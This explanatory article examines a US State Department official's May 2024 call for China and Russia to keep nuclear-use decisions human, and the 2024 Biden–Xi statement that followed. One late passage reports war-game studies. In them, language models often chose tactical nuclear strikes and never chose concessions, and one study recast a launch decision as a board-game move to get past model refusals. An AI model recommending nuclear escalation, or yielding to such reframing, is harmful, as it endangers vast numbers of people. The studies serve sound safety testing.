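# The US State Department's May 2024 call for China and Russia to keep nuclear decisions in human hands

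## What Paul Dean said on 2 May 2024

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, told journalists that the United States "would welcome" statements by China and Russia that only humans, never artificial intelligence, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made such a statement with Britain and France. China affirmed the principle jointly with the United States six months later, and Russia has since published its own wording.

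Nuclear-armed states run their forces through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that leaders rely on to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and pass orders to the forces. AI could in principle be used at any of these stages, from reading radar data to drafting options for a president. Dean spoke only about the decision itself. The United States is now modernising its NC3, which the Federation of American Scientists, in *On the Precipice* (2026), calls long overdue and less studied than the modernisation of missiles and other delivery systems.

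### The briefing

Dean was principal deputy assistant secretary in the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, directly under its head, Mallory Stewart. According to *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), an Arms Control Today interview with Stewart, the bureau carries out existing arms control agreements, checks that other parties comply and negotiates new ones. Dean is a treaty lawyer. According to Sandia National Laboratories' biography *Paul Dean*, he advised the US delegation that negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, and later served as US commissioner on the body that oversees its implementation. He later led the bureau as acting assistant secretary. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, he joined it in May 2025 and runs its nuclear policy programme.

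Dean spoke on a press call hosted by the U.S. State Department's Asia Pacific Media Hub, according to the official transcript, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). The call included six questions from reporters based in places such as Tokyo, Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Sydney. Reuters had published its story by 12:49 a.m. Washington time on 2 May, so it was probably still late on 1 May there when Dean spoke. He had recently led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam, and his opening remarks covered what he had discussed there: rules for military AI, the ban on chemical weapons, and nuclear arms control. He did not connect military AI with nuclear arms control in those remarks.

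Masakatsu Ota of Kyodo News, the first questioner, asked whether the United States and China had made progress in their discussions on military AI, whether Dean saw "any chance on the horizon" of controlling AI's application to nuclear command and control, and what was new in arms control with Russia. Dean replied at length about the Political Declaration, a US-led set of voluntary guidelines on military AI, and then about New START, but he said nothing about AI in nuclear command.

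The remark that made the news came three questions later, in reply to Colin Clark of Breaking Defense. Clark took it as given that US policy requires a human to make the final decision in the AI "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Because cyber attacks move very fast and may do no physical damage, Clark asked whether Washington would press for a "dual-track approach" in its discussions with China, with one rule for cyber operations and another for weapons that kill. Dean said he was unsure whether Clark meant nuclear weapons, but he answered about those and did not address cyber attacks. He said the United States had made a "very clear and strong commitment" that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being", and added: "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." The United States had said so publicly with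 Britain and France, he said, and would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, which would be "very welcomed in a P5 context".

Dean's call was a few sentences long and came in reply to a question about something else. He may well have prepared it, since it was settled US policy and he delivered it fluently. But he did not open with it, and he did not take up the one question that directly invited it. He did not set a deadline or offer a text to sign.

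### How the press reported it

The coverage made Dean's remark firmer and wider. In the Reuters report from Hong Kong, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, Torode (2024) wrote that Dean "urged" the two governments to match the Western declarations. "Urged" is stronger than Dean's "would welcome", but it is defensible, because a diplomat who publicly names two governments and says what he would like to hear from them is asking for it.

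Two other changes to Dean's wording matter more. Torode reported a commitment that "humans had total control over nuclear weapons", a phrase Dean never used. Total control would be a far bigger promise than the one he described, because it would cover how a state watches for attack, picks targets, and moves and guards its warheads. Dean made no claim about any of those. The Reuters opening also referred to decisions on "deploying" nuclear weapons. In military usage, a patrolling submarine's missiles are already deployed, while employing them means firing them. Other newspapers, including The Japan Times, ran the Reuters text with the same wording.

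Some outlets went further. Rai (2024), in *AI must not be allowed to control nuclear weapons*, a report for the Independent, described Dean as warning China and Russia, and the headline turned his invitation into a prohibition. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* also called it a warning, and wrongly reported that Washington had told France and Britain to keep the decision out of AI's reach. Dean had said that the three governments made the statement together. Even the specialists Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, wrote of humans always being "in control of nuclear weapons". Anyone who knows the episode only from the headlines is likely to think that the United States promised and demanded much more than it did.

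### The Political Declaration and its missing clause

The bureau's main AI project that spring, which helps explain Dean's answer to Ota, was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023) print the final text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. It is not legally binding and lists ten measures for endorsing states. For example, they should review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, test systems throughout their life cycle, and be able to switch off systems that do not behave as intended. They should also train operators to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendations without thinking.

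In the briefing, Dean singled out the measure that each AI application should have a specific intended purpose. He conceded that this sounds basic but worried about militaries buying a system built for one job and using it for another.

Dean said that 54 states, from every UN regional group, had endorsed the Declaration, and that China had not but still could. Russia was not among the 45 partner governments that the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed at the launch in November 2023. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that 161 participants from 60 countries attended the endorsers' first plenary meeting in March 2024. The endorsers had also planned three working groups.

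The final Declaration does not mention nuclear weapons, but an earlier version included a provision asking states to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear employment. The State Department unveiled that version in February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The provision's wording came from the commitment the United States had made with Britain and France the year before. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* took its headline from the provision and called it a "cardinal proposal" of the document. As of October 2023, the department had not announced any endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

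The clause was gone when the revised text appeared that November with dozens of endorsers. Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control and international security, explained why at the United Nations on 13 November, in remarks that Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes. She said many states had welcomed the nuclear statement, but consultations had shown that the link between AI and nuclear weapons "requires much more discussion". The United States removed the statement so that it would not become "a stumbling block" to endorsement.

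Jenkins did not say which states had trouble with the commitment. Lawfare takes the episode as a sign that China was not the only state wary of a commitment on nuclear command. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, gives a different reason: many signatories did not want to agree on how to constrain nuclear weapons, which they thought would legitimise them. The list of endorsers fits Depp's explanation better. The only nuclear-armed states on it besides the United States are Britain and France, and both had already made the commitment. It also includes Austria, Ireland and Malta, which belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments like these can object to a sentence about how decisions on nuclear use should be made without wanting a machine to make them. Still, nobody has published the consultations, and states that never endorsed may have objected on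 other grounds.

Either way, the Declaration that Dean offered Ota did not contain an answer to Ota's question, because its sponsors had cut the relevant part. The Declaration has since lost momentum in Washington. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a shift from multilateral leadership on military AI under President Biden to a more isolationist approach under President Trump, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to the Declaration's training and capacity-building as work "previously done".

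### Why the P5, and why only a statement

The clause was no longer in the Declaration, so its supporters needed another place for it. Five weeks before Dean spoke, Depp had proposed the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). These countries are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the five nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, the five undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all other members pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. NPT members normally hold a conference every five years to review the treaty, and between conferences the P5 meet to discuss doctrine and ways of reducing risk.

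The P5 was an attractive forum for Dean because three of its members had already made the commitment and the other two were the ones he named. All five have nuclear weapons, so the objection Depp describes would not arise there. The group was also still meeting in spring 2024, with Russia in the chair, though only at the level of experts. Stewart told Arms Control Today on 4 April that it was a good sign the process was continuing at all, but that Washington wanted more substance from it. The P5 leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and Depp wanted the United States to approach the first three as well.

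Other nuclear diplomacy with both countries had almost stopped. Russia had suspended its participation in New START, and Dean told Ota that he "profoundly" regretted its decision to stop implementing the treaty. According to Stewart, Russia had also kept the treaty's implementation commission, on which Dean was the US commissioner, from meeting. In September 2023 the United States sent Moscow a diplomatic note on what might follow New START. Moscow rejected it three months later, citing US support for Ukraine. American intelligence judged that Russia had stayed within the treaty's limits through the end of 2023, but Stewart said the United States could be less sure of such judgements without inspections. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

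Stewart and her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, had met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for the two countries' first arms control consultations in several years. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and agree on ways to avoid incidents in space. Liang and Kuramitsu report that on 15 May 2024, two weeks after Dean's briefing, Jenkins told a Senate committee that China had declined a follow-on meeting and had not responded substantively to the proposals. In February, China had proposed a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Stewart asked how such a promise fitted with the growth of China's arsenal, which the Pentagon expected to go from about 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030.

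This largely explains why Dean asked for so little. A treaty needs a partner willing to negotiate, as he said more than once during the briefing, and he had none. A government can issue a statement on its own, without negotiations, inspectors or concessions on the size of its forces. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recalls that the United States worked for "a couple of years" to get a similar statement from China, so Dean was publicly making a request his colleagues had already been pursuing.

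Neither government took up the invitation that day. China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. But Torode also noted that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed in Beijing on 26 April that their governments would hold their first bilateral talks on artificial intelligence. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May.

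## What it means for a human to decide on nuclear use

Dean's commitment covered only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Several of the written commitments behind it also cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand, and the steps by which the forces carry out the order. This matters because a machine could do a great deal of harm at either of those stages even if a person made the decision.

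### How the sentence entered US policy

The US commitment began as a recommendation in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission wanted the United States to state publicly, in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, that decisions to authorise nuclear use "must only be made by humans". It also wanted Washington to press Russia and China for matching statements, which Dean was still asking for three years later. The commission's wording covers only the decision to authorise use. In a footnote, the commission supported AI in early warning, where it might combine readings from several sensors and weed out false detections.

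Chris McGuire worked for the commission before moving to the White House, where he proposed such a statement in mid-2021. He told ChinaTalk that he remembers Defense Department officials reacting with "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He thinks the sentence slipped into the review almost because the department had bigger things to worry about. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, however, said in the same conversation that the drafters and the leaders who approved the review wanted language about AI in it.

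In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the U.S. Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This promise is broader than the one the commission had asked for, and it does not mention AI. It appears in a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launches, alongside assurances about alert levels and backup sensors.

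Vaddi recalled that this was a first among the P5 and that Britain and France adopted versions later that year. But Britain published its pledge first, in June 2022. The three-power working paper is dated 29 July, and the Pentagon released its unclassified review on 27 October, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Officials Outline Strategy in Nuclear Posture Review*. Vaddi may still be right that the United States wrote the sentence first. Kimball (2022), in *Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that the White House announced on 28 March that it had sent Congress the classified defence strategy, with the posture review as an annex. If that version already contained the sentence, the American text is older, but this is unconfirmed.

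### What each text covers

The British commitment is about who controls the weapons. In its defence AI strategy, the UK government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. This rules out a machine deciding to fire but leaves open how much of the warning process or the relaying of orders a machine may handle.

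The joint text is *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to that year's NPT Review Conference. In paragraph 5.vii they promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This commitment does not mention AI either. Dean therefore described it more narrowly than the three governments wrote it.

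In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the sentence into a rule for government agencies in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied a national security memorandum on AI. Agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human from informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, pointed out that agencies could seek waivers from the framework's risk-management practices but not from this ban. Because the ban depends on intent, it does not cover an agency that crowds people out without meaning to. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls it outdated and ideological. That removed the order the framework rested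 on, though his administration had restated the human-in-the-loop policy a month earlier.

The U.S. Congress declared in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". Vaddi thinks this goes beyond the posture review, because it might also require a person to be involved in each later decision, including one that a president had delegated to a commander in the field. He has a point about execution, but Congress asked for less than the Pentagon had promised on informing the president, because it welcomed AI in early warning and planning without requiring a human there.

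| Text | The decision | Informing it | Carrying it out | Mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| UK government, June 2022 | Yes | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No |
| U.S. Department of Defense, October 2022 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No |
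| Dean's remark, May 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| White House, October 2024 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U.S. Congress, fiscal year 2025 | Assumed | No | Yes | Yes |

Read literally, those texts never state that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They are written on the assumption that the president or another national leader makes that decision, and they regulate the steps around it. The versions that cover informing the decision apply only to "critical" actions, and there is no agreed list of those actions.

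### In the loop, on the loop and decision support

The Pentagon adopted its definition of "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons in general. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains that a person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A person is on the loop if the weapon can act without them and they can only step in to stop it. With decision support, a machine detects, analyses or recommends, and a person makes the choice.

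These definitions fit a drone operator better than a president. Nuclear use involves a long chain of people and machines, and a state could keep a human at the end while automating everything before. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a warning system that runs without people from the satellites to a confident recommendation on the leader's desk, and argues that it would technically satisfy a human-in-the-loop commitment. Such a system would satisfy Dean's commitment, but it is harder to reconcile with the posture review, because deciding whether the country is under attack is presumably "critical to informing" the president.

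Nearly all the serious proposals for AI in nuclear command are for decision support, which is why McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" summary of the policy. He expects AI throughout NC3 and thinks it will greatly improve early warning and detection. The commission wanted to restrict AI's role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. NC3 already includes some AI, at least on a generous definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 specialists, describes older, rule-based programs that combine warning data from several US command centres.

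McGuire is right that the policy does not ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. But his own version, "Pressing the button must stay with the president", is narrower than the sentence he helped to get into the Nuclear Posture Review. If the Pentagon automated all of its warning assessment, it would comply with McGuire's rule but probably violate the one in the review.

### Four hard cases

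If a president orders retaliation because an AI system gave a false warning of an attack, a human has still made the decision, so Dean's commitment has been met.

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the country's early-warning satellites when the system signalled one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

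Petrov, often described as the man who declined to start a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. His job was to inform the people who did. A rule that reserves only the decision for humans would have let the Soviet Union replace him with software that passed the alarm straight to the leadership. The three-power commitment covers a job like his because it includes the word "informing".

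Better software might have caught the 1983 error, because one type of sensor reported missiles and another did not. It would have helped less in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working US warning computer. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape reproduces everything the sensors would show during one. Recognizing the error required someone to look beyond the sensor data. In response to such stories, Vaddi says that nuclear states have since built systems that leave no single person in Petrov's position.

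Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is the closest thing to a machine for launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s so that its forces could retaliate even if an American strike had killed the leadership. Once in flight, its command rockets radio launch orders to the missile forces. McGuire considers it the world's only automated decision system and attributes it to Moscow's distrust of its own people to carry out an order. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that in all known nuclear command arrangements, a leader decides and a human chain of command passes on the order.

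The best-known insider account, from the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, falls between the two. Leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, the decision would pass to a small crew in a bunker, who could launch the command rockets. On this account, people remain in the system, and activating it is closer to delegating authority in advance than to handing it to a machine. But Yarynich was describing the Soviet design. Russia has acknowledged that Perimeter still exists but has not published how it works, so outsiders cannot be sure that the crew is still there. If it is not, a leader who activates the system is making a conditional decision to launch, and a machine determines whether the condition has been met. That would be inconsistent with the three-power wording, and arguably with Dean's as well. The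 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence anticipated this problem and doubted that a political pledge would sway leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

A less exotic case is a strike that follows a first human order. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", an attack on China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit their targets without further human approval. The United States has no such capability in its nuclear delivery systems, and he is thinking about 30 years ahead. McGuire goes further, saying that once nuclear weapons are flying, "all bets are off", and AI might be making even employment decisions, "but not the initial one". His forecast may be realistic, but it does not match what the governments wrote. The three-power commitment covers decisions on nuclear employment generally,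 with no exception for later ones. The posture review covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it, which would mean little if machines were making the decisions in between.

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, could take days to reach its target. A ballistic missile also flies with nobody aboard, and nobody thinks this breaks the rule, but it arrives in about half an hour. During Poseidon's longer journey, the war might end or the reason for the launch might turn out to be a mistake, and it is not publicly known whether Russia could recall the weapon. Poseidon probably meets a decision-only commitment if a person orders the attack and picks the target, but a version that patrolled and chose when to attack would not. McGuire says American officials have long worried about accidental use of Poseidon. For the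 foreseeable future, he would be comfortable with a second clear line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, because they would add little to what missiles and crewed systems can do. None of the texts explicitly includes such a line.

### "Necessary but insufficient"

Most critics of the commitment accept it but say it does not go far enough. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, thinks in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that automated launch is the easy risk to rule out. He worries more about the information leaders will have when they decide. The Air Force alone has over 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and far more ordinary intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems feed into them or could. An error in one can spread to others. Leaders might have only minutes to decide and might not know that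 AI had shaped the information in front of them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

Automation bias makes this worse, because people under stress tend to defer to the machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that this deference can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop, who only watches the machine make decisions. This could happen without any change to the rules or the org chart.

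The phrase "necessary but insufficient" comes from Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where Dean now works. They write that having a human in the loop "may be" necessary but insufficient, because new technologies can undermine the information on which people decide. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and is not a consensus document. It also warns that an adversary could use commercial data to find the people who run nuclear forces, then deceive, harass or extort them, a threat that has little to do with machines making decisions.

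The argument about short decision times is weaker, at least for the United States. The U.S. Department of Defense maintains that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, and that it does not rely on launching while under attack. The three-power paper has a separate pledge to give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis. A country that has time to wait also has time to check its computers' output. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop hoped that faster analysis by AI would give leaders longer to think, but some feared that it would encourage them to decide faster.

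Some evidence on what language models might recommend comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both players chose at the same time from options running from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents occasionally made a chosen action more extreme. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a lower level. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The experiment was small and artificial. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive, but they were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. There were no human players, so the games cannot support McGuire's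 remark that AI is more prone to nuclear use than people are, although Payne cites earlier work that found models more aggressive than national security experts. Framing also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presented a launch decision as a board-game move because several models refused to answer a direct question about it. All three of Payne's models have since been superseded, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do, but they are a reason to test any model before it advises anyone on nuclear options.

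McGuire replies to the critics that no other line is as clear. At the commission and the White House, he looked for other decisions to reserve for humans but found nothing definite, because automation is spreading through weapons generally and the Pentagon does not want to give up its advantages. Keeping the first-use decision human means "a very stressful few minutes" for the president, but it prevents a machine from launching the first nuclear attack since 1945. The commission also thought such pledges could be useful even though nobody could verify them, because a country that believes its rivals have not automated their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own.

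This is a good argument for having the rule, but it doesn't solve Shanahan's problem, because a president who sees only what machines have selected is still the person who decides. The posture review's wording is more useful here, because officials could cite the word "informing" to insist on people in the warning chain. They would need to work out where to put those people and what power to give them to overrule the machine. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2025 workshop knew of no US guidance for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3.

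## How China came to make a matching statement in November 2024

Washington had made a similar but broader request before. On 2 June 2023, eleven months before Dean's briefing, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, suggested to the Arms Control Association how the P5 might work together to reduce nuclear risk (Sullivan, 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The five could begin by notifying one another of missile launches, then take further steps such as keeping a human in the loop for the "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons". Taken literally, this would involve people throughout NC3, while Dean's request covered only the decision to use a weapon.

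Sullivan did not sound hopeful about China. He said it would not disclose the size of its forces, announce its launches, or keep nuclear risk separate from its other disputes with Washington, but he still offered talks without preconditions. A month earlier, his colleague Pranay Vaddi had told The Japan Times (2023) in Vienna that nuclear-armed states needed to discuss the use of AI in decision-making during crises.

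### The pledge that did not come at Woodside

Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The Saturday before, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Analysts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* doubted that either country would accept a ban, but several thought a softer statement on nuclear command was achievable. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called such a statement "the lowest-hanging fruit". Matt Murray, a US ambassador who briefed reporters before the summit, did not expect any agreement on AI.

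Murray was right. Biden announced only that experts from the two countries would meet to discuss AI risks and safety. The New York Times, as quoted by Lawfare, reported that the presidents set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command, and that Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. The Lima sentence probably came out of those conversations, though neither government has published an account of them.

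Two months later, Vaddi was still waiting for China to respond to American ideas on reducing nuclear risk. He said at an event recorded in CSIS's *The U.S. Arms Control Agenda* (2024) that Washington was open to pursuing them bilaterally or in the P5. So when Dean spoke in May, he was repeating in public a request his government had been making for at least a year.

### Did China refuse at Geneva?

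The experts' meeting that Biden had promised took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, less than two weeks after Dean's briefing. There is little evidence for the claim in some accounts that China rejected the proposal at this meeting.

US officials had set low expectations. One told reporters that the talks would be an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI, with no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). On 13 May, a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority, Liang and Kuramitsu reported.

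The delegations were also an odd choice for a negotiation about nuclear command. In *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, Watson (2024) listed American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese bodies responsible for diplomacy, science, economic planning, industry and the internet. She named no defence ministry on either side, although her list of Chinese bodies may have been incomplete.

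Watson did not mention nuclear weapons either. She said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a "stern stance" on US restrictions, which include export controls on advanced chips (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*).

The claim of a refusal comes from an event at the Council on Foreign Relations on 24 June, where Tarun Chhabra, a National Security Council official who had co-led the American delegation, spoke about AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that during the Geneva talks, Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. But the newspaper gave no source for this and quoted Chhabra only on the American position.

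According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post asked Chhabra whether nuclear command and control had come up at Geneva and whether the two sides had agreed to focus on it. He replied that the United States did not want autonomous systems near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that its allies widely agreed. When she asked whether that included China, he said twice that it was "not agreed by China to date."

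Chhabra therefore confirmed that China had not accepted the principle by late June, which does not necessarily mean that China had refused it. He did not say that the subject had come up at Geneva. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), a Reuters story from November, reported that the talks there had apparently not touched on nuclear decision-making.

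Some evidence supports the Washington Times's account. Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, told the same audience in June that the two countries had held an initial discussion on AI. He thought both understood "on some level" the challenges it posed to nuclear command and control. This suggests that American and Chinese officials had discussed the matter, possibly at Geneva. The newspaper may also have had a source it did not name. But publicly available evidence does not prove that China refused at Geneva, and the newspaper probably read too much into Chhabra's answer.

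### Seoul

Sullivan visited Beijing in late August. A US official later said that the two governments had been working since that trip towards a last meeting between Biden and Xi. On 9 and 10 September, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The first had been held in The Hague in 2023.

The summit produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which calls for "human control and involvement" in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 60 countries adopted it but China did not. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

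The Blueprint bans nothing, though AFP's headline was *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Most of the provisions AFP describes are not about nuclear weapons. For example, one is that military AI should comply with the law and be "ethical and human-centric". A government could have declined to join because of any of these provisions, and roughly 40 of those attending did not join. The nuclear passage also echoes the three-power commitment, which covers more than the decision to use a weapon. China's refusal is therefore little evidence of whether it thought a human should make that decision.

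The length of the negotiations makes China's agreement in Lima look less like a reversal. Sullivan wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (reposted 2026) that the joint statement took "more than a year of negotiation". If so, Chinese diplomats were already discussing a bilateral statement with the Americans when their government declined to endorse the multilateral one.

### The sentence in Lima

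Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Officials had given no hint of a nuclear statement. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2024), held three days before the meeting, one official said there was no "long list of outcomes or deliverables". The official also said that each country had given the other advance notice of an intercontinental missile launch that year, for the first time. The United States had proposed launch notifications a year earlier and received no substantive reply. China had evidently become willing to do some of what the United States wanted, at least once, without committing to a notification system.

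According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The sentence does not mention AI, but the context implies it, because the sentence comes between one on AI safety and another on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

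China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two English accounts the next morning. In the formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" the same need in otherwise identical words, again directly after a passage on AI, but there is no sentence on military AI. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). This fuller account includes the sentence on military AI, with the phrase "prudent and responsible", and uses "affirmed" instead of "stressed", so it nearly matches the American one.

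The Chinese-language readout, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, ties the nuclear point to AI more closely than either English version does. The nuclear point is the last clause of a long sentence that begins with the two countries' dialogue on AI governance, so a Chinese reader would have little doubt that the alternative to human control was a machine. The clause, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, means roughly that humans should continue to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

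All these versions are much narrower than the three-power commitment because they cover only the decision, not the steps that inform it or carry it out. The Lima sentence would not stop either country from automating its warning systems or the transmission of orders, and it does not cover the information a leader sees before deciding. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the Lima sentence was "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American policy.

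The wording is also a little looser than Dean's request for a statement that only humans make the decision. The natural reading of "human control over the decision" is the same, but a government that wanted some latitude could argue that a leader who switches on an automatic system in advance, and can switch it off, still controls the decision. Nothing suggests that China or the United States holds this view.

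### Was it an agreement?

When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan indicated that it had: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." According to a White House transcript, he called it "the start of something" and said that the two leaders had agreed on the need for human control, that this was the first time their countries had made the statement, and that the readout would present it as an agreement.

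Vaddi disagreed with calling the matching statement an agreement. He told ChinaTalk that in the history of US–China arms control, it counts as a win "when you get the same sentence on two readouts", and he thought this one showed that the two countries shared the same intent.

In the American readout, the leaders "affirmed" a need but did not "agree" to do anything, which is closer to Vaddi's account than to Sullivan's. The readout also makes no promise like Dean's earlier one that the United States "would never" hand the decision to AI. The two governments did not sign a document, define human control, arrange to check on each other or schedule a follow-up meeting.

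The two governments had negotiated the wording, and the Chinese spokesperson listed it among the "common understandings achieved" at the meeting. It is fair to say that Biden and Xi agreed on the point, but calling the result "an agreement", as some coverage did, leads people to expect obligations that do not exist.

Sullivan made only modest claims about the statement's practical effect. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. On this view, the statement mattered mainly because it was a first. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would build on it.

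### Why China waited

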